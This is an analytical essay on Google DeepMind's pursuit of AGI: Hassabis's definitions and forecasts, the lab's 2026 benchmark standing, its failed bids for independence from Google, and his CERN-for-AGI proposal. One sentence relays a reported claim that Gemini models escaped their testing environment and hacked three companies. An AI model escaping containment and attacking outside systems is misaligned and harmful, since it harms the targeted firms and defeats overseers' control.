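# Google DeepMind's leaders on building AGI together and on leading the race to it

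## Google DeepMind and the race to build AGI

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, under the name DeepMind, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Google bought the company in 2014, after the founders bargained for some say over how Google would use their work. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The laboratory became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work on AlphaFold. The laboratory's best-known product is now Gemini, the family of large language models behind Google's chatbot.

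Hassabis was chief executive until 5 August 2026. He is now the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, runs it day to day as a senior vice president under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nobody has taken over Hassabis's title of chief executive.

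For years Hassabis has also said that the last steps to AGI should be a joint international effort, similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He has mostly said this while running one of the few laboratories with a realistic chance of building AGI first.

### What Hassabis means by AGI, and when he expects it

People use the term AGI for anything from a program that can do most office work to one that beats every human at everything, so a forecast of AGI means little without a definition. Hassabis sets a high standard, defining AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can and I mean all". He gave this definition at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked him about a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that the field had more or less passed AGI already and should talk about superintelligence instead. Hassabis rejected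 this, saying that AGI has a scientific meaning and nobody should turn it into a marketing term. Gary Marcus, an AI critic who shares Hassabis's definition, quotes the exchange from a transcript in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

Hassabis then explained what "all" covers. The system would have to come up with an important new mathematical conjecture, not just solve a hard one. It would have to invent a theory of physics on the level of general relativity, or a new genre of art. He also included the physical skill of elite athletes, which extends the definition to robotics. He thought the systems of January 2026 were nowhere near this standard.

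Hassabis has also proposed a concrete check, the "Einstein Test". As Free Press Journal describes it, examiners would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did by 1915. The test is useful because the examiners know the answer and the system has never seen it, provided that nothing written later has leaked into the training data, which would be hard to guarantee. But hardly any human could pass it. Hassabis measures AGI against the best that humans have ever done, so a system could do the work of most lawyers and programmers, and disrupt labour markets or computer security, well before it counted as AGI in his sense. Anyone who wants to share "the last steps to AGI" therefore has to decide how early those steps begin.

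Google DeepMind's researchers have also used a scale of levels instead of a single threshold, and the laboratory's 2025 paper on technical safety uses such a definition. From here on, "AGI" has Hassabis's meaning unless the level-based one is specified.

His forecast stood still for most of a year and then moved fast. In March 2025 he told reporters in London that AGI would begin to emerge in five to ten years, according to StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*, which cites CNBC. He gave Axios the same range in December 2025, and gave it again at Davos in January 2026. Since the range stayed the same while the calendar advanced, the implied date was slipping a little, from 2030–2035 to 2031–2036. Then, at Stanford shortly after Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said "2030 plus or minus a year", as Marcus quotes him. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*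 that AGI was two to three years off, which means 2028 or 2029; Tom's Guide reported the interview in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Over nine months the near end of his window had come forward by about three years and the far end by about seven. (Press accounts differ on some of the figures in between, as Free Press Journal points out, but they agree on the direction.)

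Tom's Guide attributes his change of mind partly to progress with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. That progress is real, but it is hard to reconcile with what he had said was missing. In the Axios interview of December 2025, he expected AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo or the transformer, the network design behind today's language models (reported in RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*). In April 2026 he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. Neither Tom's Guide nor Free Press Journal names a breakthrough of that size in its account of the October forecast, and neither mentions robotics, so he may have been answering a slightly easier question than he did in Davos.

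The number also warrants some care because Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. The forecast can still be sincere, but it is also part of that campaign. Marcus sided with Hassabis's January position and wrote, before the models of autumn 2026 appeared, that AGI will not come this decade.

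### Being ahead, being decisively ahead, and finishing together

A laboratory has a *competitive lead* when it is ahead of its rivals in capability by any margin. On 28 October 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on a widely used index of model capability, one point more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By mid-November, Google had lost this lead to a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

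A *decisive lead* is one large enough for its holder to decide how AGI is used without rivals' consent. Nobody has one. For example, one laboratory might have an AGI that could do ten years of research in a few months, while every competitor was at least a year away from anything similar. That laboratory, or its government, could then choose who got access and on what terms, and the others would have little to bargain with.

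In a *collaborative endgame*, rival developers or states take the last steps to AGI jointly or under shared rules. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might move their best models and researchers into one international laboratory.

Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether a competitive lead can become decisive. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a laboratory that is three months ahead might use its better system to extend its lead. If rivals can reproduce each advance within weeks, being ahead brings prestige and customers but little else. The autumn of 2026 looks more like the second case, but that doesn't rule out the first, which concerns systems more capable than the ones on sale.

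### Where the developers stood in late 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now also called SpaceXAI). The strongest Chinese developers include Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Google's position among them has risen and fallen more than most.

Google was ahead at the end of 2025. Its Gemini 3 beat the competing models, and OpenAI declared an internal "code red", as Google had done three years earlier when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. At its developer conference in May 2026, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and at the start of August it had only smaller "Flash" models to show. Three engineers at the laboratory, interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), blamed the delay on a failure to prioritize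 coding. One of them said that Google had been busy protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals focused on coding and agents. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic.

In August, Micah Hill-Smith, who heads the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's best released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and one or two Chinese laboratories. He also thought Google could do very well in the AI race overall without the best model, since it has its own chips and cloud, and products that billions of people already use. That is a fair point about Google's business, but it has less bearing on who reaches AGI first, which is the race Hassabis's proposals are about.

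Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. It went on to the next generation instead, which Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* treats as a deliberate choice. Kavukcuoglu announced the new flagship in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September, ten months after Gemini 3. Google gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders and took part in the US government's voluntary scheme for pre-release access to models. The caution followed a September report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, businesses and ordinary users on 13 October in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

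Argon's ranking depends a lot on who measured it. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Argon came first outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's own table, against three for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two for Claude Opus 5.5. At launch it also matched Astra on the index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many separate tests. Four weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised index with more private test questions, and Argon fell to 50, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 57. Part of the drop probably comes from the new mix of tests. The revision added a heavily weighted set of scientific tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal, and Argon was already more than ten points behind Astra on an earlier version of that set in Google's table.

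Google regained first place a day later. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced what Google called its strongest model, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 on the same revised index. Carbon came first on four of the nine tests and second to Opus 5.5 on a separate index for coding agents, the area where Google had been weakest. The lead lasted two or three weeks, until Claude Fable 5.2 took first place (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives its score). On 18 November, Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced a cheaper model for coding and analysis.

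Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, gives yet another order. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published Arena's rankings for 23–29 November in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The table shows some of these rankings beside the Artificial Analysis scores, which date from late October except for Fable 5.2's.

| Model | Developer | Artificial Analysis index | Arena, overall | Arena, front-end coding |
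|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 1502 | 1822 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | 1527 | 1769 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | 1507 | 1820 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | not in top ten | 1764 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | 1520 | not in top ten |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | 1483 | 1683 |

Google held the first three places in the overall vote, with Neon third (level with Meta's Muse Wonder), and a fourth Gemini 4 model, Hydrogen, entered the list in 17th place. Anthropic held the first three places in front-end coding, the building of web pages and interfaces. The votes measure which models people prefer, which is not quite the same as what the models can do, and the gaps are smaller than they look. On the usual formula for such ratings, the 44 points between Carbon and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro mean that voters would prefer Carbon about 56 times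 in 100. The Artificial Analysis index puts the Chinese model much further behind. It seems safe to say that Google is one of three developers at the very front, leading on some measures and trailing on others, and that no developer's lead has lasted long lately.

One of the laboratory's engineers told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race". Google responded to its bad summer with a reorganisation, and then released four new models in about two months. One would expect this from a company trying to win. But the laboratory's co-founder, who thinks AGI may be only two years away, has long wanted the competitors to take the last steps together. How can a laboratory call for a joint project and compete at the same time?

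## A single careful laboratory, independent of its owner

In DeepMind's first years, building AGI together and leading the race to it hardly conflicted, because the founders hoped to have no serious competitors. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), calls their idea the *singleton scenario*, in which one laboratory builds AGI on humanity's behalf and makes it safe before release. The word "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. Hassabis pictured a secluded research centre where a small group of elite scientists would work only on AGI. Mallaby traces this picture to the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and to the novel *Ender's Game*. Hassabis identifies strongly with the novel's hero, a gifted boy whom the military trains on a space station to save humanity from aliens.

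He described the last stage in March 2022 on DeepMind's podcast. He told the host, Hannah Fry, that as systems got close to AGI, it might be best to stop pushing their performance and study them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and couldn't do. The world's best scientists should then drop what they were doing and help, he said. He said he had already raised this with the mathematician Terence Tao and told him it was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis.

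### The plan as an argument

Written out, the founders' reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. One laboratory will be so far ahead that it can stop near AGI and nobody will overtake it.
2. Its researchers will notice that they are close before they have built something dangerous.
3. They can work out how to make the system safe in the time that their lead gives them.
4. Nobody who owns or funds the laboratory can order it to carry on, or to release the system early.

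If all of this is true, the first AGI will be safe, and the people who worked to make it safe will control it.

The careful laboratory's lead has to be longer than the time its safety work takes. If making the system safe takes two years and the nearest rival is nine months behind, a laboratory that stops to do this work will finish fifteen months after the rival reaches AGI. Stopping would only change who gets there first. A competitive lead of a few weeks is far too short, so the plan needs something close to a decisive lead. The laboratory also has to keep that lead while its researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies.

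The plan's success also depends on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knew in 2010 and nobody knows now. A laboratory that expects to need two years and has a lead of three may find after three years that the problem is still unsolved. The plan doesn't cover that case unless the laboratory can indefinitely keep everyone else from building AGI, which would take more power than most people would want a research laboratory to have.

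It is also hard for a laboratory to keep its lead while staying independent of an owner. Staying far ahead in AI takes a lot of computing power, and whoever pays for it can usually threaten to stop. The founders ran into this problem within about three years.

### What the founders got from Google in 2014

The venture capitalist Peter Thiel had backed DeepMind in 2010, but by late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Hassabis disliked raising funds and wanted the time for research, so the company looked for a buyer. Facebook offered more than Google, but Mallaby writes that Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg and turned him down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, already an investor, also tried to buy the company. Hassabis sold it to Google for about $650 million,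 mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power.

Of the three founders, Suleyman pushed hardest for conditions on the sale. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the best known condition, the ethics board, when news of the sale broke. The founders also obtained a ban on military use of their technology, but the ban didn't last. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported another condition in *1843*, a magazine published by *The Economist*. His source said that the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, signed before the sale, gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

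On paper, this agreement comes close to the independence from an owner that the plan requires. But a veto that begins only with AGI gives the founders no say over the systems that come just before it, which are the ones Google would want to sell. Someone also has to decide when a system counts as AGI, and a stricter definition leaves more systems outside the veto. Under Hassabis's strict definition, a system could do most office work and still fall short of AGI, so Google could have used it as it liked without breaking the agreement.

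A second weakness is that Google kept control of the money and the computers throughout. A board can forbid a company from releasing a system, but it can't easily force the company to pay for two years of safety research on a system it isn't allowed to use.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, came as guests and listened to DeepMind's plans. The board does not seem to have met again.

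In December 2015 OpenAI launched as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk as co-chair and Hoffman and Thiel among its funders. Mallaby reports that Hassabis was furious. He had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and he thought they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Mallaby writes that for people at DeepMind who believed in the singleton scenario, the founding of OpenAI was like the biblical Fall.

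Hassabis's anger is understandable, but the meeting probably didn't give anyone the idea. In May 2015, about three months before the meeting, Sam Altman had written to Musk that nobody was likely to stop the development of AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. What Musk and Hoffman heard at SpaceX may have made the matter feel more urgent to them.

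The emails also help explain why the singleton scenario failed. In February 2016 Musk complained to his colleagues at OpenAI about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with AGI, and that they didn't want Musk to be able to do so either. Musk also distrusted Google, DeepMind's owner. He had reacted strongly when Larry Page, Google's co-founder, told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

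The argument above depends on an unstated assumption that other capable people will let one laboratory go ahead alone. Hassabis knew his own intentions, but people who didn't know or trust them saw a small group inside a giant company planning to be the only ones with AGI. The better the plan seemed to be going, the more reason they had to start their own laboratory. This is a general problem with trying to prevent a race by winning it early, even when everyone is honest.

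The meeting is also relevant to any plan in which rivals share what they know. DeepMind wanted overseers who understood AI and had enough influence to challenge Google. In 2015 there weren't many such people, and some of them were rich enough to fund a competitor. DeepMind told them its plans, and they had no obligation to stay out of the field afterwards. A collaborative endgame would require companies that already compete to disclose much more to each other.

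### How ChatGPT finished off the lead

OpenAI's founding ended DeepMind's hope of being the only serious laboratory, but DeepMind stayed in front for several years. AlphaGo's victory came three months after OpenAI's announcement. But DeepMind missed scaling, the discovery that language models improve fairly predictably as developers give them more data and computing power. Mallaby describes Hassabis and his colleagues around that time dismissing OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering with little intelligence in it. That engineering mattered a great deal, and by about 2019 DeepMind was falling behind in the approach that led to today's models.

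Even then the laboratories were cautious about releasing what they had. According to Mallaby, OpenAI abandoned this caution in November 2022, hurrying ChatGPT out because it had heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Mallaby writes that the reasons for going gradually "crumbled" once the public had taken to ChatGPT. Five months later Hassabis told him that this was wartime, and that "OpenAI and Microsoft have literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

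Hassabis was describing the pause near AGI, with Tao and the others coming to help, as late as eight months before ChatGPT. By then the idea already depended on OpenAI also stopping, or being further behind than it was. After ChatGPT, it was hard for anyone at Google to believe that OpenAI would stop or was that far behind.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that the race was inevitable, but his own material leaves room for doubt. The first split came from a falling-out among a handful of people in California, and had little to do with China or any law of economics. A false rumour set off the scramble over chatbots. Different people might have behaved differently, at least for some years. Still, the plan was fragile because it depended on no other wealthy and talented person ever deciding to compete, and it would probably have failed at some other point.

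### Project Mario

The ethics board had failed as a check on Google, so the founders tried to change who owned and governed the laboratory. Also in August 2015, Google announced that it would reorganise under a holding company, Alphabet, with Google as one subsidiary and riskier ventures alongside it as "Other Bets". This meant DeepMind could become a separate company in the group, with its own board. The talks about this were code-named Project Mario. Mallaby gives the most detailed account in a chapter that the magazine *Colossus* published on 31 March 2026.

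The proposed board had nine seats: three for DeepMind, three for Alphabet and three for independent members. If the board decided by simple majority, winning would take five votes, so DeepMind and Alphabet would each need two of the independents. If Alphabet wanted to release a system and DeepMind thought it unsafe, the independents would decide. This is weaker protection than the founders' plan called for, since Alphabet could still win by persuading two people. It is also much more acceptable to everyone else, because DeepMind couldn't do as it pleased either.

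Much would then depend on who chose the independent members, who could remove them, and which decisions came to the board. A board that votes on the release of AGI but not on the annual budget has the same weakness as the 2014 agreement.

In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the binding contract, but Google went back on it on 21 November. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, was the central figure in the reversal. He had been saying publicly that year that Google was moving from a "mobile-first" to an "AI-first" world. DeepMind was important to that strategy, and it would have been strange for him to let a nine-member board, with only three members from Alphabet, decide what Google could do with its most important technology.

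Mallaby describes tense relations between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017. Pichai comes across as rather short-sighted about how far AI could go. Google's founders, Page and Sergey Brin, took the long-term prospect more seriously and best understood why DeepMind wanted special treatment. But they had stepped back from running the company, so they were the least involved in deciding whether DeepMind got it.

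The founders' remaining leverage was the threat to leave. Mallaby reports that they looked for outside funding and had an exit plan involving about $1 billion. That was a lot of money for a research laboratory in 2016, but DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, so $1 billion would have covered less than two years of losses at that rate. The same accounts show that Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An independent DeepMind would also have needed new customers, because its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. As the talks went on, DeepMind's rising costs made it harder for the founders to leave.

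The founders kept trying, and early in 2018 they put their case to Alphabet's board in a paper. They also came up with a new kind of organisation, the "global interest company", which would answer to the interests of the world at large rather than to shareholders. Parmy Olson describes this idea in *Supremacy* (2024), her book about Hassabis and Altman.

Google ended the talks in late April 2021, and Olson broke the story in *The Wall Street Journal* the following month. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises the options DeepMind's leaders had proposed, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Google replied that this made no sense, given how much money it had put into DeepMind. Instead, it offered to have DeepMind's work reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives. The Verge, citing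 a tweet by Olson, identified this board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review body.

The 2016 proposal had included seats for DeepMind and for independents, and both groups had now lost them. A council of Google executives can't protect DeepMind from Google, which was the purpose of the whole effort, though it can certainly stop a reckless project.

Google's reply about the money has some force, because the company had paid for nearly everything that made DeepMind valuable, and its shareholders could reasonably ask why it should give that away. The founders answered that powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity", in the *Journal*'s paraphrase. But that argument also counts against the singleton scenario, because a non-profit DeepMind, alone in front with AGI, would still have been a single entity that nobody outside had chosen.

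### Who told the story to whom

These events have fewer independent sources than they appear to have. Olson wrote both the *Journal*'s story and *Supremacy*, and most of what other outlets wrote in 2021 repeats her. Her article's account of the founders' plans relied on people familiar with them. Mallaby, by contrast, had over thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis alone, according to a review on tianpan.co (2026). His account includes the dates, the code name and the board seats, and it tends to show events as Hassabis saw them. Both writers give less detail about Pichai's side of the argument.

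The accounts agree on the outcome but differ in emphasis. The 2021 article gives the impression that DeepMind negotiated for years and lost at the end. In Mallaby's account, DeepMind came very close to independence in 2016, and the next five years look more like a long retreat. Both could be right if Google let the talks continue after it had already decided the main point. Olson's focus on legal forms makes the failure look like a company refusing to give up an expensive asset, while Mallaby's focus on personalities makes it look like a handful of powerful men failing to trust one another.

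A DeepMind spokesperson played down the outcome at the time, telling The Verge that the laboratory had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet and continued to have operational autonomy. This was true in the sense that DeepMind still chose most of its own research, but the founders had been asking for the power to refuse Google on a matter that Google cared about, and they hadn't got it.

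Even DeepMind's operational autonomy shrank soon afterwards. In February 2023, Alphabet announced that it would move DeepMind from Other Bets to corporate costs, because DeepMind's technology was going into the group's other businesses. Fortune (2023) noted this change in April, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. ChatGPT was threatening Google's search business, and Google needed DeepMind's researchers to work on its products. Losing the lead therefore also weakened DeepMind's case for autonomy.

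### The reorganisation of August 2026

Google announced the latest change on 5 August 2026 in two memos to staff, published as Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements, and that the two had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis would also keep leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers.

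Hassabis presented the move as his own decision. He wrote that he felt AGI was close and wanted the time "to focus on the big picture". He also told the staff that Google had everything it needed to lead and that he firmly believed it would. Pichai wrote that the company had to accelerate. The two memos contain both halves of DeepMind's position, but responsibility for them was now divided between Hassabis, who would think about how AGI should arrive, and Kavukcuoglu, who would try to build it. In a statement included in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that the mission was unchanged and stressed velocity.

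Some evidence supports the official account. Semafor reported, as relayed by The Decoder, that Hassabis had handed over daily operations about a year earlier, that nobody forced him out, and that he found management unfulfilling. Consistent with this, Hassabis wrote in his memo that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". A former employee told Fortune (2026), more critically, that people in the London office's Gemini area rarely saw him.

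Staff spoke of power shifting to Google. One engineer told Fortune that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, and others described a constant pull towards Mountain View, Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

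Seven people who knew the Gemini effort well talked to Cai for *Les coulisses des changements au sein de la direction de Google*, the French version of a Reuters report. Two of them said that Brin had been urging senior AI staff to devote themselves fully to Gemini. In April he spoke to hundreds of employees at a meeting and pressed the laboratory to go faster, as Anthropic was pulling ahead with its Claude Mythos model. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) notes that he had done much the same after ChatGPT. On 6 August, the day after the memos, staff learned at a meeting that some teams were leaving DeepMind for Google proper. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's role, the structural changes or the staff's concerns.

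Google told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the last word on major decisions at DeepMind. A chair often has the power to overrule or dismiss the person who runs an organisation, but Hassabis seems to have neither power. In his memo, he writes of advising.

The two accounts are compatible. Hassabis may well have wanted to give up management, and Google may have been glad that he did. Cai recalls an earlier Reuters investigation which found that Hassabis had resisted some projects that could have brought Alphabet revenue or helped it in the race. After the formal schemes failed, DeepMind's independence rested largely on the standing of Hassabis, a founder with a Nobel Prize who could refuse things because Google didn't want to lose him. Kavukcuoglu has been at the laboratory for 13 years and may share all of Hassabis's convictions, but he reports to a superior in Mountain View and has been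 told to catch up.

According to the same memos, Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, and Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers, were leaving to start an independent public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Google would be a founding investor. A spokesperson said that Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The two engineers got something like what DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for with Project Mario, an independent company with a public mission and Google's money, but they weren't taking Gemini with them. Google seems to have been willing to accept independent AI companies in general, but not to make one out of the laboratory it relied on.

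### The move of the responsibility team

Later that month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, and studying how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. The newspaper had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays its report.

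Some of the team worried that their work would suffer. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports their concern that the team might become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. Citing Quartz, Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reports that Helen King, who has led responsibility work at DeepMind, gave assurances about the team's access, computing power and headcount.

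A respectable argument for the move is that people who test a product should perhaps not report to people who are in a hurry to ship it. But a lobbying department also has an interest in the results, because it has to tell governments that Google's models are safe, and an alarming test report makes that harder.

Google had also argued the opposite two years earlier. *Building for our AI future*, from April 2024, announced that Google was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If closeness helped in 2024, it is hard to see why distance should help in 2026, when the models are much more dangerous. King's assurances could make up for some of the distance. The practical test is whether the team can still get an unfinished model in time to delay its release, which outsiders cannot currently check.

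### Would independence have made cooperation easier?

The founders wanted independence so that they could stop. A collaborative endgame would require more than that, because the laboratory would have to share its best work with competitors or accept rules that it didn't write. An independent DeepMind would have had some advantages. A board with a duty to the whole world could in good conscience hand the world's most valuable technology to an international project, whereas the directors of a company like Alphabet would find that very hard to justify to shareholders. An independent DeepMind could also have kept Hassabis's promise that it would join such a project.

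Independence might also have reassured the rivals a little. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, so a DeepMind outside Google might have seemed less threatening in 2015, leaving one less reason to found OpenAI. But Musk objected to Hassabis and the idea of one mind in charge, and changing the company's legal form wouldn't have resolved that.

OpenAI is the best evidence on the other side. It began with much of what DeepMind's founders wanted. A non-profit board controlled it, and its 2018 charter promised that it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It then needed billions of dollars for computing, took the money from Microsoft, and started the rush to build chatbots. The board had the formal power to overrule everyone else, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, it couldn't enforce the decision.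 The staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

An independent DeepMind would have faced the same need for money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes the sale to Google as the laboratory's great advantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling for funds while Google can pay out of its profits. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how well "Google plus Demis" had fought back. Having an owner doesn't remove the problem completely, since DeepMind's researchers complain that they can't get enough Google chips while Google sells them to Anthropic (CNBC, cited in The Decoder). Still, OpenAI and Anthropic show that an independent laboratory could have raised the money, though it would have had to sell products and release new models often enough to keep investors interested. On this evidence, an independent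 DeepMind would most likely have become a third company of that kind, freer than it is now to choose its projects but under just as much pressure to win.

The nine-seat board's power to stop DeepMind would also have been more useful in 2016 than in 2023. DeepMind had a real lead in 2016, so stopping could have allowed some months for safety work. By 2023, OpenAI would have carried on. Stopping would then have helped only if DeepMind's rivals stopped too, and no arrangement between DeepMind and Alphabet could bind OpenAI or Anthropic. That would take an institution outside all of them, such as the CERN for AGI that Hassabis later proposed.

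## A CERN for AGI

Hassabis has described this institution mostly in interviews and on stage, usually in two or three sentences at a time. Both the role he proposes for it and his confidence that anyone will build it have changed over the years.

### From safety research to the last steps

In October 2023, a week before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Milmo's (2023) *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* reports that he wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the panel of scientists that assesses climate research for governments. Next he hoped for "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", and perhaps one day a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would audit AI systems. Slashdot's *AI Risk Must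 Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* reproduces the passage. The CERN he described in 2023 was for safety research, and he didn't suggest that anyone should build AGI there. He also said that none of these comparisons was directly applicable to AI.

A year later, on DeepMind's podcast in 2024, he used the name for a much larger idea. He said he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of work on AGI. The word "still" is consistent with what he told Fry in 2022 about calling in the world's best scientists. He probably had the larger idea all along and gave *The Guardian* a version that a summit of governments could act on.

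In April 2025, DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported that Hassabis was calling for a CERN-style research hub for AGI and a monitoring body like the IAEA. That month he told TIME that he lay awake over cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the "final steps of AGI" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

He was vaguer at public events that year. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that rules had to be international because otherwise nations would compete. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* noted that he had no specific plan for getting them to cooperate. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's communiqué. In London in June, he again asked for "some sort of international cooperation or collaboration" but said it looked difficult in the current geopolitical climate, according to ABS-CBN's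 *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025).

Hassabis was asked about a pause at Davos in January 2026. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had always dreamed of the best minds in the world doing the final steps together, "in a very rigorous scientific way". Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help to work out what people want from the technology. He added that it would be no use for one company, one nation or even the whole West to do this unless the rest of the world agreed, at least on some minimum standards. In April he sounded less hopeful. He said in remarks published by Fortune (2026) that DeepMind was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories.

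By May 2026, Hassabis was speaking of the idea in the past tense. He said at Stanford that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN", where the best minds criticised each other's ideas and tested every step (transcript in McDowell, 2026). He described the real environment as probably the most ferocious competition there has ever been, with a race between the United States and China on top of the race between companies. Two months later, he put his name to a proposal for a US watchdog that would screen the most advanced models but leave companies to build AGI (interview in Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

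His proposals therefore became more modest as he came to expect AGI sooner. This is understandable, since treaty organisations take a long time to set up, but it means he is asking for less when, by his own account, the need is greatest.

### What ten more years would cost

At Stanford, Hassabis also said the slower route would have been worth it. AGI might have arrived ten years later, he argued, but society wouldn't have had to wait for the benefits, because the researchers could have turned parts of their work into specialised systems along the way, such as more AlphaFolds, to cure diseases. The careful treatment would have applied only to the general system.

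AlphaFold is good evidence that this can work. DeepMind predicted the structures of 200 million proteins and gave the predictions away, though Hassabis thinks they would have been hugely valuable as a proprietary product. He says three million researchers in 190 countries use them.

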